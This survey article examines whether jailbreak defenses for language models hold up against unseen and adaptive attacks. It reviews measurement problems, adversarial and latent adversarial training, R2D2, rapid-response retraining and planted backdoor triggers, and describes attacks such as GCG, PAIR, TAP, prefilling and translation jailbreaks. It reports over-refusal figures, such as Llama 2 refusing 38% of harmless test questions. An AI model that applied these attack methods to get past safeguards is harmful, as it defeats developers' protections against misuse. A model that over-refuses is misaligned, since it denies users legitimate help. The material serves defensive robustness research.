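# Can AI Defenses Stop Attacks They Were Never Trained On?

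## What counts as an unseen attack

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots and software agents on these models, and they train the models to refuse requests for dangerous help, for instance with weapons or hacking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Developers usually respond by collecting jailbreaks and training the next version of the model on them, but people then find new ones.

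Attack-free defenses are meant to break this cycle. Their developers use no examples of attack inputs, hoping the defenses will stop jailbreaks nobody has written yet. Checking whether they do is hard because "new attack" can mean anything from a rewording of an old trick to weeks of work by someone who has read the defense's source code.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. An early version of GPT-4, for example, answered even unsafe prompts helpfully, according to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), and OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

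*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) names two common techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a scoring program to their choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In constitutional AI, an AI system does much of the comparing, using written principles. OpenAI has since moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training in which the model first learns to reason over the text of a safety policy. The model then receives a reward that rises with an answer's helpfulness and falls with the severity of any harm in it. The resulting models can give the safe part of an answer and withhold the rest.

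All of this changes how likely each possible answer is, but a harmful one can remain possible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without a jailbreak. An AI judge, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

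### Scoring attacks and refusals

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack works. Researchers who count requests commonly mark one as a success if any attempt at it gets through:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful attempt ÷ all requests tested

A rate of this kind rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better.

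Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. The judge is often another AI model or just a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues tried attacks in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic on 50 requests and three models, which makes 150 cases. The attacks were counted as successful in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were missing, and in 2.7% when an AI judge looked at the substance. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 520 responses from one model and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges disagreed about which of two models was easier to break.

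Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared when they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities accurately. A rate over one attempt is not comparable to a rate over 90 attempts, but papers on defenses mix such rates.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest does this with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?") and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions.

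A model that refuses a lot is not necessarily hard to misuse. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and gave unsafe answers to 0.16%. Readers need both rates to judge a defense. Some developers publish both, including Anthropic, which discusses them side by side for its model Claude Opus 5.

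### New prompts, new families, adaptive attackers

Suppose a developer trains a defense on 1,000 role-play jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a fictional scene. The easiest test uses new prompts from the same family. A harder test uses a family absent from the training data, such as jailbreaks that rely on translation. The hardest test uses an adaptive attacker, a person or program that studies this particular defense and designs or optimizes attacks against it.

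An unseen attack is a kind of attack that the builders did not use to make or tune the defense. If they used only role-play jailbreaks, a translation jailbreak is unseen, but a new role-play prompt is not. An adaptive attacker may start from a kind of attack the builders used or from a new one, but designs the finished attack to beat that particular defense.

The figures in this table are invented. In each row, the attacker submits one prompt for each of 200 harmful requests. The adaptive attacker can first practice on a copy of the system.

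| Test | Requests for which the attack works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New role-play prompts | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Translation jailbreaks, absent from training | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Adaptive attacker | 174 of 200 | 87% |

A developer who published only the top row could truthfully report that the defense blocks 98% of unseen jailbreaks. The top two rows are static tests, which use attacks that were collected beforehand and do not change in response to the defense.

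Real evaluations do not always separate these cases neatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of training, which comes close to the new-family test. OpenAI also ran adaptive attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their attacks over several turns. When these attackers are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n.

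*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) provides a cleaner new-family test, using attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained their detector, AdvGuard, on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. This test can't show whether the detector is very general or whether the four families share some giveaway that an attacker who knew about AdvGuard would remove.

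Adaptive attacks can also succeed more often simply because they get more attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tested AI agents against AI attackers in 21 scenarios, some of which involved prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads). Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first move counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to adjust. But the agents had no memory between rounds, and a fixed 1% chance of success per round would give about a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 rounds. Repeated attempts may therefore explain some of the rise, possibly most of it.

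### What the attacker can see

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguishes three levels of access that an attacker can have to a language model.

- With outputs only, the attacker sends text and reads text back, like any customer of a chatbot.
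- With output probabilities, the attacker also sees how likely the model considered each possible next piece of text. A refusal that was nearly something else then looks different from a firm one, and the attacker can tell which changes to a prompt help.
- With the full weights, the numbers that make up the model, the attacker can watch its internal states and calculate directly how any change to the input would affect the output.

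The same defense can score well at one level of attacker access and terribly at another, so a success rate means little until the level is known. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a defense that holds against an attacker with the weights also holds against one without them, but the reverse does not follow. A result against attackers who see only the model's outputs may still be the relevant one for a company that keeps its weights private, but it can't be for an open-weight model.

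Knowing how a defense works is different from having access to the model. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the full design, since designs leak and a secret design is hard to replace. Knowing the design raised the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' attack on one prompt-injection defense from 76% to 95%.

### How the image-classifier defenses fell

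Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples, and many groups published defenses against them in the mid-2010s.

One defense, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. Other groups stopped trying to classify altered pictures correctly and tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they examined. Their results for one detector, tested on images of handwritten digits, are close to those in the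 invented table. It caught 98.5% of new adversarial images when the attack didn't take it into account. When the attack targeted the detector, it succeeded every time and only had to make the changes to the images about 10% larger.

The best-known retest covers nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Attacks on image classifiers generally follow the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to the input would increase the classifier's error most. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defenses worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding random steps or using operations that have no gradient. Misclassified images still existed, but the standard attacks could not find them. The researchers estimated the gradient by other means and broke six of the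 seven defenses completely and one partly. For four of the defenses, the table shows the share of altered images that the classifier still labeled correctly. The defenses were tested on different datasets, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Defense | What it does to the image | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rewrites each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
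| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads it at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves it toward what an image-generating model rates as likely | 46% | 9% |

After that, authors knew they were supposed to try adaptive attacks on their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen later defenses whose authors had all attempted adaptive tests. Authors may not be the best people to break a defense they have spent months making work.

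### What went into a defense, and how hard anyone tested it

The ICLR results are discouraging for attack-free defenses. All four defenses in the table are attack-free in the form shown there, since none of them needs adversarial examples. The two defenses whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce both used adversarial training, which trains a model to behave correctly on inputs or internal states altered to make it fail. The stronger of the two, which keeps searching for the most damaging changes throughout training, still labeled 47% of altered images correctly.

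What data a defense was built with and how severely it was tested are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Building a defense without attack examples gives a reason to hope that it is not tied to particular attacks, but the evidence for that has to come from tests against new attack families and adaptive attackers. Similarly, a poor result for an attack-trained defense under adaptive attack is little evidence about an attack-free rival that has only been through static tests.

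*AttentionSwitch* (2026) makes a fair comparison by changing the training data and keeping the tests the same. Its defense adjusts some of a language model's internal components. One version was trained on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak around them, and another on those requests plus two families of jailbreaks. The plain version rejected 96.4% of attacks on average and the other 96.6%, with over-refusal at about 10% for both, so the jailbreak examples added almost nothing in this experiment. The experiment was about unseen families, though, and doesn't show how either version would do against someone trying to break AttentionSwitch in particular.

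Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, the two image defenses that survived, both have serious limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Randomized smoothing comes with guarantees, but they typically cover only changes too small for the eye to notice.

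For language models, researchers have tried five main ways to do without attack examples:

- Worst-case training alters a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, in the most damaging way an optimizer can find, and trains the model to behave well anyway.
- Randomized smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers, which can yield a certificate, a mathematical guarantee against every attack within stated limits.
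- Pessimistic value estimates give low scores to actions or answers about which a system has little data, so that unfamiliar territory counts as risky by default.
- Changes to internal representations disrupt the patterns of activations that go with harmful output, whatever prompt produced them.
- Training on written principles gives the model a text about how it should behave and why, in place of a catalog of attacks.

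Some defenses fit more than one category. Nasr and colleagues class Circuit Breakers, a well-known method that changes a model's internal representations, among the defenses trained on existing attacks. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to follow written policies and also trains it on attacks that other AI models generate.

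## The baseline of training on known attacks

The obvious baseline for attack-free defenses is the usual practice of collecting or generating attacks and training on them. This practice has a better record than one might expect from the steady supply of new jailbreaks. The two image defenses that withstood the 2018 retests both used adversarial training.

### The min-max objective

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model to make its average error on a set of examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same problem with an opponent added:

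min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label.
- D is the distribution that the examples come from, and E means the average over it.
- θ stands for the model's weights, which the developer controls.
- δ is the change an attacker makes to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For pictures, S might contain every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount.
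- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The inner part, the maximum, is a search for the most damaging allowed change. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in S and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leaves S, they move back to the nearest allowed point. The outer part is a training update that adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The old changes may no longer be the most damaging after the update, so the search has to start again.

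Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on a picture of a cat, and the worst allowed change to the picture raises the loss to 2.3. Adversarial training tries to reduce the 2.3 rather than the 0.1, which is already so low that ordinary training can improve it very little.

If training gets the worst-case loss close to zero, no change in S will fool the model on the training examples, whichever attack produces it. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of attacks, but it covers only the changes in S and holds only if the search finds the worst of them. Mądry and colleagues checked the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that other attacks using the gradient would not find anything much worse. Even so, against the strongest attacks in the tests, the trained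 models correctly labeled only 89% of altered handwritten digits and 46% of altered color photos.

Both conditions are harder to meet with language. Nobody has a good definition of S for text, since a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request and still ask for the same thing. The search is also slower, because words can only be swapped for other words, not adjusted slightly like pixels. Some researchers speed up the search by altering the model's activations instead of its input. Others still use text attacks and have to decide where to get them.

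### Fixed attacks and a moving opponent

The option that takes the least compute is to collect attacks once and train on them, as StruQ and Meta SecAlign do for prompt injection. A fixed list of attacks replaces the inner search. Those attacks may have been the worst ones for some earlier model, but the list stays the same as the model changes during training. Once the model handles them all, it has nothing more to learn from the list, even if it has other weaknesses.

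The alternative is to keep looking for attacks on the current model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model act as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender, the defender answers, and a judge model scores the result. Some of the requests are harmless, and the attacker is also rewarded if the defender refuses one of those, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

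The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on fixed attacks and, separately, through self-play. The original model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of one set of disguised harmful requests. Training on fixed attacks cut this to 50.5%, and self-play cut it to 37.2%. On a set of human-written jailbreaks, however, the two methods had nearly equal rates, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

Self-play has its own version of the min-max guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe by the judge's standard. Their trained models are far from equilibrium. X-Teaming, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, worked for 76% of harmful requests before self-play and still for 66% afterwards.

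*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a guard, a separate model that screens requests before the main model answers them. One guard trained on a fixed dataset written by the final, strongest version of an attacker. The other trained on attacks that the attacker aimed at it throughout the attacker's development, with the same budget and number of samples. The first guard caught 89.6% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks, and the second caught 95.0%. The first guard had the strongest attacker's prompts from the start, so the second guard's advantage seems to come from training on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, rather than on stronger attacks.

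### R2D2, trained against one attack

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is a clear example of what training on known attacks does and doesn't achieve. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *HarmBench* and used it to train their own model. They also built a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models.

Its opponent in training was GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to optimize a string of text added to a request. GCG was very slow. A single attack on a model of this size took 20 minutes on an A100, a high-end AI chip at the time. The researchers therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them throughout training, instead of starting afresh each time. At each of 500 training steps they did the following:

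1. They drew eight attacks from the pool.
2. They improved each one with five steps of GCG against the current model. This is the inner search, cut very short.
3. They updated the model's weights on the improved attacks. This is the outer update.

Every 50 steps they also reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. Building eight new attacks from scratch at every step would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

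The update combines three losses. The first is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model begins the harmful answer the attack is meant to produce. This loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training focuses on the attacks most likely to work. The second loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful.

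The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base model with much the same code. The rates are shares of test cases across all the benchmark's text requests.

| Attack | How it works | Success on Zephyr | Success on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimizes added text using gradients | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses fixed templates that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
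| AutoDAN | Evolves new versions of human-written templates | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | Has another AI model keep rewriting the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Does the same, but explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 did very well against the attack it was trained on and reasonably well against two others. The training made little difference against PAIR and TAP.

Zephyr is also an easy model to improve on. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and not to refuse, so any refusal training would have produced some of the gain. Zephyr complied with 83% of HarmBench's standard requests, which come without extra context, when asked directly, and R2D2 complied with 1%. TAP succeeded against R2D2 on 76.5% of those requests, and GCG on 0%. So R2D2 had learned to refuse plain requests and to resist GCG, but not to refuse the same requests when they were reworded.

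Llama 2 7B showed the opposite pattern, with GCG succeeding 32.5% of the time and TAP only 9.3%. Meta had trained Llama 2 over several rounds of human red teaming, and the red teamers' attacks probably looked more like TAP's rewrites than GCG's optimized strings. The two models differ in many other ways, and Llama 2 was prone to over-refusal, but each was most resistant to attacks similar to those its developers had used.

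*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* later reported an adaptive attack that succeeded against R2D2 100% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.

### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

R2D2 was trained against only one kind of attack, so its failures are weak evidence about a model trained against dozens. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks for its benefits to extend to others.

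In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make the best argument that this could work. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques, or skills, from earlier ones. For example, a role-play jailbreak in Zulu might be new as a whole, but a model could already have been trained on role-play and translation separately.

To test the idea, the researchers went through 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills that the attacks relied on and compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills. Language models wrote a readable description of each entry. In dictionary learning generally, each item is a list of numbers, s, and the aim is to approximate it as a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

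s ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ

The d's are the entries and the c's are their weights. The approximation is sparse if most of the weights are zero, so that it uses only a few entries. If a few old skills are enough to approximate a new attack, the attack is arguably a recombination of them.

Dabas and colleagues found that skills from earlier attacks effectively accounted for attacks published later, with only a few skills needed at a time. The fit improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

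This is suggestive, but a good fit after the fact is fairly weak evidence. A bigger dictionary will almost always fit better, even when the attack is truly new. Researchers also read each other's papers, so published attacks may have more in common than private ones.

The training results are more persuasive because they test whether the dictionary is useful before new attacks appear. In Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), the model trains on many combinations of skills from the dictionary instead of on complete attacks from the literature. This substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while over-refusal stayed low. Both the variety of skills and the number of training examples mattered.

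Qi and colleagues' guard gives some idea of how much variety can help. They left certain attack families out of training altogether and measured how often disguised requests from those families got past the guard. After training against an attacker with 50 strategies, the guard let through 54%. The rate fell to 26% as the attacker's collection grew to 200 strategies. Two comparison guards help to explain the drop:

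- One kept training against the original 50 strategies and ended at 49%, so extra training alone did little.
- The other faced a growing collection that did not adapt to the guard's weaknesses, and it ended at 38%.

A good part of the improvement therefore seems to come from variety, and much of the rest from targeting the guard's weaknesses. But about a quarter of the attacks from new families still got through, which is a lot if an attacker can try more than once.

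Other evidence suggests that different jailbreaks have less in common than the hypothesis implies. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) describes an experiment with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether a jailbreak will work. The researchers took ten successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The main exception was a Mistral model without safety training, where the probes transferred better.

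If jailbreaks shared most of their parts, the probes should transfer better than this. Dabas and colleagues could reply that nine attacks are too few to cover the parts of a tenth, and that predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is a different task from refusing it. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure to generalize can count as a gap in coverage.

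### Retraining after the first examples

A developer who can't predict the next attack might still be able to react to it quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) examines how much a defender can learn from a handful of successful jailbreaks.

They used six attack strategies against three models of the time, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a filter that screened incoming requests. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. In a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model then generated about 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. In the most successful of the five defenses they tried, they retrained the filter on the imitations and harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that it would refuse as often as before.

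They tested the filter on new requests using the same strategies, and on variants of the strategies that the defender had not seen. One variant disguised requests with a different code from the one in the examples. With one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the first test and by 93.6% on the second. These reductions are relative to the original rate, so an attack that had worked on half of all requests would afterwards have worked on about 0.2% in the first test and 3.2% in the second.

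Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the filter on the observed examples alone, the average attack success rate over both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

Peng and colleagues call the second test "out-of-distribution", but every variant belonged to a strategy the defender had already seen. The test shows that slightly modifying a known attack is often not enough to get it past the filter, but not how the filter would handle a seventh strategy or an attacker who knows how the retraining works. The researchers raise the possibility of such an attacker but leave it to future work.

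The security company Sangfor Technologies has since built a product along these lines. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's small guard, which adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples, then AI agents generate about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the guard. The agents focus the new data on the kind of mistake the current guard is making, such as blocking too much or too little.

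The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without people having to take over. Some authors work for Sangfor, and the company decided what counted as handling a threat. Of the six threats that the paper examines, three were new attack techniques, and the other three were not jailbreaks but kinds of harmful content that the guard had never been trained to block.

Somebody has to notice an attack before the developer can retrain on it, however fast the retraining is. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can spot harmful answers after the model has given them. They point out that this is a poor fit for cases where a single answer could do serious damage. An attacker who needs only one set of dangerous instructions may get them before the filter has any examples to train on. Retraining works better against misuse that takes many conversations, because the developer has time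 to respond before much harm is done.

### Whether "unseen" still means much

If Dabas and colleagues are right, few attacks are new in every part. A test that leaves out one attack family may then be easier than it looks, because attacks from other families in the training data still use the same skills. AdvGuard's near-perfect score on left-out families of prompt-leakage attacks could be an example. Judging such a score requires knowing which skills the training attacks covered as well as which families they came from.

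The number of possible combinations is still a problem for the defender. Qi and colleagues point out that their attacker, with 200 strategies and up to three steps, can choose from about eight million sequences. Nobody can train on all of them, so even a model trained on every individual strategy has to generalize to new combinations, and an attacker needs only one on which it fails. In that sense, most attacks in practice are unseen, even if they use only known strategies.

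*AttentionSwitch* complicates this, because its defense did about as well when trained on plain harmful requests alone as when two families of jailbreaks were added. Among versions trained on a single jailbreak family, the one trained on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.3% of attacks on average and the one trained on GCG attacks rejected 97.2%, both with over-refusal at about 11%.

Recombined skills can't explain why the plain version did about as well, since plain requests contain no jailbreak skills. A more natural explanation is that the defense detects the harmful request and largely ignores the jailbreak wrapped around it. R2D2 evidently did not learn to do this, although it trained on a stronger attack. An adaptive attacker might still find a jailbreak that hides the request from the defense. But if a defense can learn what harmful requests have in common, its developers may not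 need a catalog of jailbreaks to train it on.

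## Worst-case training on internal perturbations

Worst-case training on internal perturbations uses the same min-max objective as other adversarial training, but the adversary changes numbers inside the model instead of words in the prompt.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A series of layers then transforms these lists, each layer working on the output of the one before, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the lists, unlike words, can change by any amount, so an optimizer can follow the gradient to a damaging change in a few steps.

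A developer can take a plain harmful request that the model refuses, search for a small change to the model's internal activations that makes it comply, and train the model to refuse despite the change. Developers hope that jailbreaks cause similar changes, in which case the training would also protect against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. Chatbot users can't edit activations directly, but the edits stand in for the effects that unknown prompts might have on them.

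The developer still needs a collection of harmful requests, and many versions of the method also need examples of harmful answers.

### Latent adversarial training, step by step

The best-known version is latent adversarial training (LAT), where "latent" refers to the model's internal states. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into two functions. The first, f, covers everything up to a chosen layer, and g covers the rest. The objective is:

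min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This objective differs from Mądry and colleagues' only in that the change δ enters in the middle of the model and y is the answer the developer wants. The size of δ may not exceed ε.

1. The developer chooses where to apply the change. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and settled on fairly early ones for language models, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got better results from four evenly spaced layers at once. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) recommends avoiding very late layers.
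2. The developer sets ε. People can look at a picture and judge whether a change to its pixels is small, but a distance between activations has no obvious meaning. Researchers mostly try several values and keep the one that works best. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used LAT as a comparison method, set the limit at 6.0.
3. With the weights held fixed, the optimizer searches for a damaging δ, using the same small steps along the gradient that Mądry and colleagues used on pictures. The sparse-autoencoder study used 16 steps.
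4. With δ held fixed, the developer updates the weights to make the right answer more likely. Training on ordinary conversations alongside this helps to keep the model useful. Then the search starts again on the updated model.

This search can reach some internal states that no text produces. Casper and colleagues see that as an advantage, since the search can trigger a failure without anyone finding the prompt that would cause it. To limit how far the search can go, they restrict each activation to the range found in the current batch of examples.

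### Untargeted and targeted changes

Casper and colleagues used untargeted changes, which make the right answer less likely without specifying what the model should do instead. They compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs, or on embeddings for text, in three settings.

LAT's clearest gain was on images. The researchers fine-tuned an image classifier and tested it with 18 attack methods not used in training. For each kind of training, they plotted the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones, then measured the area under that curve. LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage on human-written attacks was only 1.1%.

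The third setting was text generation with Llama 2 7B. The researchers planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model produce a set response, and then tried to train them away without using the triggers. LAT did better than embedding training with one training dataset and worse with the other. Some configurations of both methods strengthened the trojans. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, and the main text does not state how much compute they used.

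Sheshadri and colleagues made LAT targeted. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The inner search now looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Suppose the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.1%, and the search finds a change to the activations that raises this to 60%. The training update makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely under that change, so the next search has to find a different one. The search may alter activations only at the positions of the prompt, because otherwise it could write the harmful answer directly into the part of the model that produces it.

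The main jailbreak experiment added embedding training and LAT to refusal training. On Llama 2 7B, this combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and usefulness, and it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The table shows the share of attacks on Llama 3 8B that an AI judge counted as successful.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding training and LAT |
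|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompts combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR. The last column combines two additions, so the table doesn't show LAT's separate contribution. The combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers also jailbroke their Llama 3 model by hand.

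Their backdoor experiment is a cleaner test of whether LAT works against unknown inputs. The researchers took five models with planted triggers that caused harmful answers and, without using the triggers, trained the models to prefer harmless answers. Adding LAT to this training greatly reduced the effect of all five triggers. In one model, the average safety score of triggered answers was −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with LAT added, where higher is safer. Much like a developer facing a new jailbreak, the researchers knew roughly what the bad behavior looked like but not what would trigger it.

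Targeting seems to help a lot against some attacks. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of LAT on Llama 3 8B. On HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 39.0% of the time against the untargeted version and 11.3% against the targeted one. A random-search attack from the paper that broke R2D2 succeeded 85.5% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the same attack succeeded 77% and 67% of the time, so most of the advantage disappeared.

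### Does robustness carry over from embeddings to text?

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that withstands changes to its embeddings also withstands text attacks. They perturbed only the embeddings, using ten search steps per example.

They tried two ways of updating the model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. CAPO measures how far training has shifted the model toward the refusal and away from the harmful answer, compared with the original model, and aims for a fixed amount of shift. Going past that amount raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything, so CAPO doesn't use the ordinary conversations.

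The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and 40 harmless requests with similar grammar. The attack columns show the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None added | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None added | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
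| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 7.5% | 64% |

Both methods clearly made the models more robust to GCG, an attack that neither method trained on. CAPO also made them more robust to PAIR's rewritten requests, but CAT hardly helped against these on two of the models. Each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

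The perturbations were essential, since training Gemma with CAPO but without the embedding attacks did not improve its robustness. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This evidence is limited because the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, and GCG is the only text attack the correlation covers.

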